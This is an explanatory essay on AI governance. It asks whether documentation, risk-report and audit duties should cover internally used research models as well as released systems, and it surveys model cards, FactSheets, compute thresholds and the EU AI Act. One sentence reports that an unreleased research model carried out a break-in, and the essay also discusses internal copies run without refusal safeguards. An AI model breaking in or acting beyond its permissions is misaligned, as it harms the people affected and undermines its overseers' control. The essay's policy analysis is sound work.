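# Which AI models should carry documentation, risk-reporting and audit duties: deployed systems or research models

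## Documentation, risk reports and audits, and what they can attach to

Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have developed three kinds of duty for AI developers, who may have to document a model, report the risks it poses, or submit to an audit. These duties borrow heavily from the regulation of ordinary products, and most begin when a developer releases or sells a model. But much AI use happens before then, and some models never reach the market.

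Suppose a company trains a model and runs two copies of it. It sells access to one copy, and only its own researchers use the other. Which of the two should the company document, report on and open to audit?

The case for covering the paid service is more obvious. It reaches far more people, some of whom will try to misuse it, and its customers have little means of inspecting what they rely on. The reason to cover the researchers' copy is what the company lets it do. Companies often run internal copies with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, as Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). An internal copy may execute code on company servers, alter experimental software or launch new training runs, which a public chatbot cannot do. Users, journalists and competitors also notice when a product misbehaves, but people outside the company cannot see an internal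 tool misbehave. Internal use can also be extensive. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as reporting that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a model can cause harm without ever reaching outside users. An unreleased OpenAI research model did so in July 2026, when it carried out a break-in.

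### Models, systems and products

The two copies are the same model in two different systems. A model is a trained set of numerical parameters, or weights, that turns inputs into outputs. A system is a model together with the interface, tools, instructions and safeguards through which people use it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and found little agreement on the distinction. They collected 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model.

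Under their own test, a component belongs to the model if it consists of trained parameters. The model also includes the architecture, which is the exact specification of how the parameters combine. The weights are therefore part of the model, and an adapter, a small set of extra weights from later training, is part of the model it modifies. The standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation are not part of the model, and neither is a database that the system consults while answering. Filters that block dangerous requests are harder to classify, because some are hand-written rules and others are trained.

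If the researchers switch off a filter built from hand-written rules, they change the system but not the model. If they retrain their copy to stop refusing requests, they change its weights, and a description of the sold model may no longer apply to theirs. According to Kwon and Casper, companies keep such "helpful-only" versions for research.

Regulators who target either a model or the service built on it can miss the other. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, citing the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy changed the service, but the data may have remained in the model's weights. In a Shanghai case of September 2025, by contrast, the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material because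 it traced the chatbot's behaviour to what they had built around the model.

A product is whatever a developer offers to outside users, paid or free. It is usually a system, though a developer may also offer the bare weights. Companies often blur this distinction by selling a bundle of weights, filters and instructions as a "model". A research model, also called a research artefact, is one that a developer builds or keeps for study or development and does not offer as a product.

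The categories "deployed system" and "research model" can overlap. The European Commission considers that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, will typically be a system because it has some form of interface. The researchers in the example need an interface too, so their copy also runs inside a system. It differs from the paid service in who can use it. Internal deployment means using a model or system only inside the organisation that built it, and external deployment means making it available to people outside, although statutes define "deploy" in their own and sometimes narrower ways.

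### What each duty produces, and for whom

Documentation describes what data went into a model, what its developer intends it for, how well it performed in tests and where it fails. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), envisages brief labels for the general public and confidential disclosures to government about large training runs. But *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024), a review of 39 studies, found that developers made up 61% of the intended audience for documentation formats and end users 11%. The main burden is staff time, since people fill in 78% of the formats by hand and gathering the information is tedious.

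In a risk report, the developer judges what could go wrong and how serious it would be, and states what it has done in response. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) sort the contents of reports on models in internal use under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They intend the list for both public documents and private periodic reports to regulators. The burden comes partly from testing and partly from disclosure itself, because a precise account of a weakness can help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold some details of how their models might assist with chemical or biological weapons.

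An audit is a check against stated criteria by someone with access to the evidence. The auditor may be internal, but Brundage and colleagues argue that companies should not assess their own work and that auditors should be independent outsiders who can see non-public information. Under their proposal, the auditor would give the full conclusion to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a shortened version. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous oversight several million dollars a year.

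A million-dollar audit would be a small expense for the developer of a leading model, but it could exceed a university laboratory's entire project budget. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training programmes for the most advanced 2026 models in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the audit would add less than one per cent to that cost.

Estimates of the cost of legal compliance are even less reliable. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance, repeats a 2021 estimate that assessing one AI system costs €7,500, while *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for making a system or model comply with the EU's AI Act. Part of the gap arises because the two figures cover different tasks. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls such estimates "notoriously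 unreliable", and they are a weak basis for deciding whom to exempt.

The three duties also differ in what they can apply to. A developer can document a set of weights that nobody uses and report on their dangerous abilities, but it can report on usage and safety mitigations only once the model is part of a system that somebody is using. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making, because a sound model in a careless organisation is still a risk. Whether a model should carry duties may therefore depend on the duty.

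### Four meanings of "research"

An exemption for research models is hard to define because the term has several meanings. It can mean a model trained by a university or similar institution, or one built for knowledge rather than revenue. Companies often use it for a model they have not yet released. It can also mean a model whose developers post the weights online with a paper.

A model can easily count as research in one of these senses but not in another. A university can build a tool that a hospital then relies on every day. A company can train a model to misbehave only so that its safety staff can study the misbehaviour; the model's purpose is research, though its builder is not a research institution. Weights posted with a paper may be research in form, but anyone who downloads them can put them to work immediately.

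A model released as research can still be well documented. NTIA contrasts BLOOMZ, a language model from the BigScience research project, with OpenAI's GPT-4, a commercial product. BLOOMZ came with a concise model card, a detailed account of its training data and a technical paper. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, its hardware or the make-up of its training data.

The hardest case is the researchers' copy in the opening example. Staff who use a model to write code and analyse experiments are doing research, but they are also running a tool that creates commercial value. Kwon and Casper argue that this use is both operational and developmental, which makes it hard for regulators to separate the two. A narrow research exemption would burden ordinary experiments, while a broad one would exempt a company's most powerful internal tools from oversight because researchers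 use them.

### Triggers and training compute

A trigger is the event or property that starts a legal duty. Legislators can choose among training compute, capability, developer size, internal use, release and kind of use. The first three mostly determine which models or companies a rule covers, and the last three mostly determine when the duty starts. Many rules combine both kinds.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into producing a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For a standard language model there is a common rule of thumb:

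training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with one trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need roughly 2×10^26 operations. Outsiders can calculate this total if the developer publishes the parameter and token counts. If it doesn't, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, sometimes infers the total from benchmark scores. Its low-precision estimates for two of Anthropic's 2024 models are 1.6×10^25 operations for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6×10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

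Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can predict it before training starts and because, as Epoch AI observes, it tracks benchmark performance reasonably well. Epoch AI also warns that a fixed threshold will catch more and more models unless legislators raise it. Early rules focused on pre-training, the first and largest pass through the data, but Brundage and colleagues point out that two other uses of computing power have since grown in importance: reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards good outputs, and the extra computation a model performs while answering. California's method, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, but the computation used while answering still falls outside any measure of training.

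Capability is closer to what people fear. Brundage and colleagues use it to define the frontier, which they take to be general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. They concede that proxies such as compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. A capability trigger needs agreed tests and somebody to run them, and general tests can miss a specialised model with one dangerous skill. Legislators can use both kinds of trigger. Under the EU AI Act, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), either evaluations or a compute figure can place a model in the most demanding class.

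A duty based on developer size is easy to apply because size can be read from company accounts, but it exempts small firms even if they build dangerous models. Release gives a duty a public, dated starting point, which internal use often lacks. Kwon and Casper write that a model may pass from occasional experiments to daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. A duty based on the kind of use, such as screening job applicants, is tied to a concrete harm, but it suits general-purpose models badly because developers cannot list in advance what people will do with them.

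### The example model

Applying all the laws to one hypothetical model makes them easier to compare. The example model is a general-purpose model that a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains with 2×10^26 operations. Experts cited in *SB 53 FAQs* estimate that a run about half that size costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, so this one would probably cost more than $100 million. The figures are deliberately large so that when a duty doesn't apply to the example model, the reason will seldom be that the model or the company is too small.

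The model passes through four stages. During training, the company saves and tests interim versions. Then only staff use the model, to write software and run experiments. Next the company sells access through a service, keeping the weights on its own servers. Finally the company publishes the weights with a paper, and anyone may download them. Real companies skip stages or run several at once, and staff usually keep using the model after sales begin. Each trigger, used alone, would start the duties at a different point.

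| Trigger | In training | Staff use only | Sold through a service | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Begins when the run crosses the line | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Capability | Begins if tests of an interim version show it | Begins if later tests show it | Continues | Continues |
| Size of developer | Already met | Already met | Already met | Already met, though not by every downloader |
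| Internal use | No | Begins, at an uncertain date | Continues while staff use it | Continues while staff use it |
| Release | No | No | Begins | Begins here if the company never sold the model |
| Kind of use | No | Only if staff put it to a listed use | Depends on the customer | Depends on the downloader |

If duties apply only once a model is released, the company decides when they start. It could keep the model at the second stage for a year, use it to write much of the code for its successor, and then release only the successor, in which case the duties would never apply to the first model.

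## Model cards and FactSheets

Voluntary documentation formats, on which several laws now build, also tend to apply from release onward. The best known date from 2018, when AI researchers began adapting documentation from older industries. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset creators follow electronics manufacturers, who supply a datasheet with every component. Each dataset's datasheet would explain why the creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what uses they recommend. Within months, a team at IBM proposed FactSheets for AI services, and a team mostly from Google proposed model cards for trained models. Neither team gave instructions for models that are never released.

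### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, recommend that anyone who releases a trained model publish a one- or two-page record with it. They were responding to failures in commercial face recognition systems. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that such systems could not detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that they made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Developers' documentation did not mention these errors, which were discovered only after people were using the products. A model card therefore reports performance separately for different groups, and for combinations such as older women, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

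Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers including engineers choosing between models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's output. Their main example is a nine-section card for a small classifier that detects whether the face in a photograph is smiling.

| Section | What the developer states | Entry for the smile classifier |
|---|---|---|
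| Model details | Who built the model, when, its version, type and licence | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1; a neural network of a type common in image recognition |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, describing images to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Tested by age and gender; race, skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
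| Metrics | Measures of error and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates |
| Evaluation data | Datasets used for testing | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details, or basic ones if the data is confidential | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both, with margins of error |
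| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and advice | No results by race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or not male |

The metrics section matters because a model can do well on one error rate and badly on another. Two of the four rates on this card are:

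false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP)

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

Here FP is the number of unsmiling faces that the classifier labels as smiling, TP the number of smiling faces it labels correctly, and FN the number of smiling faces it misses. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so many of the older men labelled as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the classifier also missed a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may suit an application that picks out "fun moments" but may be a poor choice for a varied public.

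Mitchell and colleagues also prepared a card for a classifier of toxic comments from Jigsaw, a Google sister company. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 treated them more evenly. A card for version 1 would have described version 5 inaccurately, so they want developers to update the card with every release.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" says the format's main weakness is that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's honesty. It considers it unlikely that cards will soon be standardised strictly enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommends other checks alongside them, including audits by outsiders.

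As for research models, Mitchell and colleagues say the format can describe any trained model, but they address their recommendation to people who release one. They expect the card to follow a review that weighs the foreseeable benefits of a model's "use or release" against the risks. The word "use" could cover a model that only staff work with, but they do not develop the point. They mention research institutions only once, to say that companies and academic groups may disclose different amounts of detail.

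### FactSheets and the supplier's declaration

In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) chose to document the service a customer pays for. A speech translation service, for example, may combine three models: one recognises words, another translates them and a third produces the new audio. The customer sends in a recording and receives another without handling the models. Arnold and colleagues add that a system made from safe components can be unsafe, though a careful designer may be able to build a safe system from unsafe components. Separate documents on the three models therefore would not settle whether the translation service is safe.

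The supplier writes the FactSheet, and the main readers are software developers who want to build on the service but may know little about machine learning. Arnold and colleagues expect software to fill in most of the FactSheet while the supplier is building the service. The supplier issues a new version whenever the service changes. The supplier can add test results to an existing FactSheet but cannot delete any.

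FactSheets copy the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a supplier assures in writing that a product meets a stated standard or regulation. The supplier runs the tests itself, whereas certification requires an independent body to run them. In the United States, manufacturers may declare many consumer products compliant themselves, but a children's product must be tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first. They hoped customers would come to expect them, as appliance buyers expect an energy label, and they foresaw compulsory certification only for services with the highest stakes.

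A FactSheet differs from a declaration of conformity because a declaration requires a standard, and without one a FactSheet is a supplier's structured description of its own service. Arnold and colleagues knew of no agreed way to choose error measures or to test how a service performs on data unlike its training data. They also argued that suppliers should not make those choices themselves, since they could pick conditions that make the product look better.

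The questions fall into five groups: purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage. Arnold and colleagues illustrate them with an invented company that checks fingerprints for the door locks of call centres. Under purpose, the company describes the service, its customers and how they use it. Under basic performance, it reports test results that no outsider has checked. The service has an equal error rate of 3.7%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepts 3.7% of impostors and wrongly rejects 3.7% of genuine users. At a stricter setting that let no impostor through in the test, it turned away 12.4% of genuine users.

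The safety questions cover bias, consent, explanations and changes in the data over time. The company admits that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour. It then reports finding no systematic differences between groups in tests on its own employees and other office workers in its building. A customer who reads both answers can see that tests on office workers could hardly have revealed a problem with manual workers.

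The security section covers possible attacks, unsuitable uses and how the supplier protects user data. The lineage section covers what an auditor would need after something goes wrong, including the training data and the dates and effects of each update. The fingerprint company trained its model on databases from the internet and made no further checks on them. When asked how it monitors the service for declining accuracy, the company answers "Proprietary". The rules allow both that answer and "N/A".

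Arnold and colleagues do not discuss models kept for research. Several of their questions, such as when the supplier first released the service and how its customers use it, assume there is a product.

### A research model with no settled use

If the company behind the example model writes a model card while only its staff use the model, it can easily state the version, describe the training data and report test results. The "intended use" is harder to state. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define uses as broadly as they like, so the company could just write "research".

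Giving the intended use as "research" would weaken much of the rest of the card. Developers are supposed to choose error measures that suit the intended use and to test on data similar to what that use involves. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operators may care most about missed targets and the people under surveillance about false alarms. If the stated use is "research", a developer has no such basis for choosing and will probably report standard benchmarks. A reader would learn how the model compares with others, but little about whether it is safe for the work that staff give it.

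The company could write a more specific card, saying that staff use the model to edit and run code on company servers, that a person approves each change, and that starting a training run without approval is out of scope. This would be informative, but it could soon be out of date. Staff might drop the approval step after a few weeks without problems, and without a new release, nothing would obviously prompt the company to revise the card. A FactSheet would have a similar problem. The company could fully answer the questions on testing and lineage but enter "N/A" for customers just as its own staff were becoming the model's heaviest users.

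The smile classifier that Mitchell and colleagues use as an example is close to a research model. They name no product that used it, and they call its test data a "basic proof-of-concept". They still list plausible uses and rule out emotion detection, which would help anyone who later used the model. A developer can therefore complete the intended-use section for a model without customers, if they can guess what people might do with it. That is feasible for a smile detector but much harder for a general-purpose model.

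Once the weights are public, a research label does little to limit how widely a model spreads. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a leading platform for sharing AI models. Among the 100 most-downloaded models whose cards discussed limitations, about 89% carried a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production" or was not a diagnostic tool. Across all cards with a limitations section, the share was about 12%. The disclaimers clearly did not keep these models from spreading, though download counts don't show whether anyone ignored the disclaimers.

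### From model cards to system cards

As companies built larger products around their models, documentation of the weights alone covered less of what could go wrong. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. A system card can cover the filters, tools and instructions around a model, much as a FactSheet covers a service.

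Developers have since broadened their use of the term "model card". Brundage and colleagues report that leading AI companies commonly call the report they publish on their latest model or system a "system card". Some companies call the same kind of document a model card, and either may discuss both the weights and the product around them. The title therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the document covers. California's SB 53 allows a developer to make its required disclosures in a document of either name.

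The shift has also left some readers knowing less about the model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not disclose basic facts about their main models, such as size and architecture. Many companies in the index publish a model card or a technical report, but these documents may state only what kinds of input a model accepts and what it produces. Mitchell and colleagues had asked for the type of model in the first section of a model card.

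If the company behind the example model publishes a system card for its paid service, the safety results may not hold for an internal copy that runs without the service's filters. Companies usually write system cards for releases, so the internal copy may never get one.

If the company followed the 2018 proposals strictly, it would have to write only a datasheet for its training data before release. When it began to sell access, it would add a model card for the weights and a FactSheet for the service. After it published the weights, the model card would accompany them, but each business that built a service on them would have to write its own FactSheet. The company would not have to document its staff's use of the model at any stage.

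### What developers write on model cards

The study by Liang and colleagues remains the largest check on whether developers complete these documents voluntarily, though its data are from October 2022. Hugging Face then hosted 74,970 models. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Liang and colleagues used software to search each card for headings and keywords that marked a completed section.

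| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described how they had trained a model much more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Only 8.1% of cards with a section on uses discussed improper ones. The share of cards with a training section was also rising over time, while the share completing the limitations and evaluation sections was falling. An earlier Hugging Face survey offers a partial explanation, since users named limitations and uses as the hardest sections to write. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 came from templates in automated model-building tools. Software can record the energy that a training run consumes, but limitations are harder to automate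 because someone has to think about how the model might fail.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset creators most often described uses and least often explained how they had collected and processed the data. If a developer trains a model on a dataset that lacks this explanation, the model card may reveal little about where the data came from, even if its training section is filled in.

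Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out whether better cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes and averaged almost 600 words. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. Their estimate of the effect was in essence a subtraction:

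effect = change in downloads of models given cards − change in downloads of control models

The results were inconsistent. For 16 models that received cards in the week of 14 November 2022, downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from 11% to 48%, while the control group showed no significant change. For 26 models that had received cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have depressed the result for the larger group. This explanation is weak, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and also affected the control models. The experiment gives some evidence that a good card can attract users, but that evidence comes from only 16 models. It also measured popularity, not whether users understood the model better or avoided misusing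 it.

Cards have since become nearly universal among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, though their quality was very uneven. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% mentioned uses to avoid. *Learning From the Best* (2026) closely examined 18 popular cards and found that 17 had sample code and 12 had a section on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse.

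These samples are smaller than Liang and colleagues' and favour well-known models, so they cannot show how much the ordinary card has improved. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports less favourable results. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, which software can assemble partly from the model's card. In the lists generated for Hugging Face models, limitations, safety information and training datasets were still among the largest gaps. According to the study, counting completed fields can also overstate quality. The same limitation applies to the 2022 keyword search.

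In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew 43 requirements for a good model card from 26 sets of AI ethics guidelines, three documentation formats, three earlier studies and ten actual cards. The original model card format covers 20 requirements and the FactSheet format covers 24. Five cards that earlier studies had praised together covered 13, and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025 covered 11. All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or tests, but none addressed how the model's outputs could be explained, and only one reported an audit. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat the card as marketing.

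Ten cards are a small sample, and part of the shortfall may come from requirements that a document about weights can't be expected to meet. One requirement is to explain how users will learn that they are dealing with an AI. A chatbot's developer can explain that, but someone who publishes only weights cannot know what interface others will build. If a regulator applied all 43 requirements to every model, even conscientious research groups would give many empty answers.

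### What leading companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, scores companies instead of individual documents. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues assessed the main model of each of 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest the results.

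The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM, whose researchers had devised FactSheets, scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

Companies were most open about what customers need or what protects the company legally. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes. They earned an average of only 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. Wan and colleagues attribute some of the secrecy to copyright lawsuits and competition. These pressures cannot fully explain it, since IBM earned every point for upstream resources while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

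Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Good capability scores help companies sell a model, but a published risk may later help someone sue them. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation the final training run used. The developers whose models probably used the most, according to Epoch AI's estimates, were the least open about it. If a law relies on a compute threshold, outsiders will have the most trouble checking the models the threshold is meant to cover.

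The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The drop overstates the change in companies' behaviour because Wan and colleagues made the test harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, partly because they reveal things that outsiders could not have found. Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

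Disclosure is also patchy after a model goes on sale, when a company may change it without telling customers. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers on how well they document such changes, and they earned an average of 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 62%, and Meta lowest. Mitchell and colleagues' advice to issue a new card with each version assumes that users can tell when the version has changed.

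The index cannot show how well research models are documented, because Wan and colleagues score only companies that released a foundation model during the year. They leave out universities and non-profit developers because their practices differ from those of companies. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, is more inclusive. It rated 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU AI Act, and the average score was 27 out of 42. The highest score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, from Swiss AI, an initiative led by two Swiss universities. Its developers designed it with the Act in mind, so its score may reflect the prospect of legal duties as much as academic habits of openness.

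## The EU AI Act: duties that begin when a model is placed on the market

The EU AI Act, which Apertus's developers had in mind, makes much of this voluntary documentation mandatory. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies that had already placed a model on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not roll back anything already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The wording that decides which models the Act covers is unchanged in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

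### Different triggers for systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many applications. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A large model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, because its range of tasks is too narrow. The example model clearly qualifies, because its training took 2,000 times the threshold number of operations and it performs many tasks.

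A system can come under the Act when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under Article 3(11), putting it into service means supplying it for first use to a deployer (a person or organisation that uses it professionally) or "for own use in the Union".

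Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A company that starts using its own model may therefore fall outside this provision, even though starting to use its own system would count as putting it into service.

The Commission's guidelines list many ways to place a model on the market. A company can offer access through a programming interface or a cloud service, post the weights for download, copy them onto a customer's computers, or build the model into a chatbot or mobile app. A company that does this in the EU is a provider there wherever it is based, including a Californian developer that sells access. Before it starts selling, that developer must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documentation for ten years.

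Most of the Act's rules for AI systems depend on what the systems are used for. They ban some practices, impose detailed requirements on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and require companies to disclose some AI-generated content. Few of these duties would apply to an internal coding assistant. The rules for models therefore mainly determine whether the company behind the example model must document it and manage its risks.

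### What providers of models must do

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to do four things:

- write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request;
- give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

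Only the training summary has to be public. The documents required by the first two duties resemble a model card and a FactSheet, but are meant for regulators and business customers. Some open-source models are exempt from these two duties, but models with systemic risk are not.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The example model took 20 times that many. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

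*The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the training-compute threshold as both too wide and too narrow. The threshold may cover so many models that enforcement becomes difficult, but it can miss a "student" model that has learned from a stronger "teacher", because the teacher's training compute does not count towards the student's total. The Commission can designate such a model individually, which partly answers the criticism. It cannot designate a specialised model, such as one built for biological research, because only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk.

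Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce risks that may arise from its development, release or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the Act, serious incidents include a death, serious damage to property and a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

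### Duties that can begin before release

The duty to notify the Commission can begin before a model is placed on the market. Developers have to reserve computing power long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week period starts then. The example model would cross 10^25 operations only 5% of the way through its training, but its developer would have known beforehand that this would happen. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

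Risk management can also begin during training. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the main pre-training run, and expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks continuously from then on, with more thorough checks before important decisions. Providers must also follow their copyright policy throughout the lifecycle. Documentation is more closely tied to release. Providers must document each model they place on the market, although in practice they will have to keep records during training to do so.

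These early duties are hard to reconcile with other parts of the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release. Read literally, these provisions mean that the developer of a model in training has no general-purpose model to notify the Commission about. The guidelines avoid this result by relying on Article 52, which refers to learning that a model "will" meet the condition, and on the Act's introductory text, according to which developers can know this before training ends.

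That reading works best for a company that plans to sell its model in the EU, because it will become a provider and regulators can reasonably ask how it managed risks before then. A company that plans never to release its model may never become a provider. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore separates two questions: what providers must do before they release a model that the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model that they only use internally.

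### The Framework and the Model Report

Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Slaughter and May point out that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signatories can still face enforcement.

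Under the code, a company writes two main safety documents. In a Safety and Security Framework, it describes in general terms how it assesses risks across its models, including the risk levels it has defined and the criteria for accepting them. In a Model Report, it gives detailed evidence about one model, such as its capabilities and evaluation results. The Framework covers the company's processes whether or not it is about to release a model, but, as Kwon and Casper point out, the Model Report is due only when the company places a model on the market.

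Other parts of the code apply earlier. Signatories agree to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to report serious incidents involving unreleased models. Kwon and Casper conclude that if a company uses a model only internally, European regulators would mostly see the company's general policy and any eventual accident, and would know little about what the model could do in the meantime.

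Once a Model Report is due, however, it covers more than the product. The company must describe how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. It must also describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. If the company in the example sold a filtered version while its researchers used one that never refused requests, the report should disclose both.

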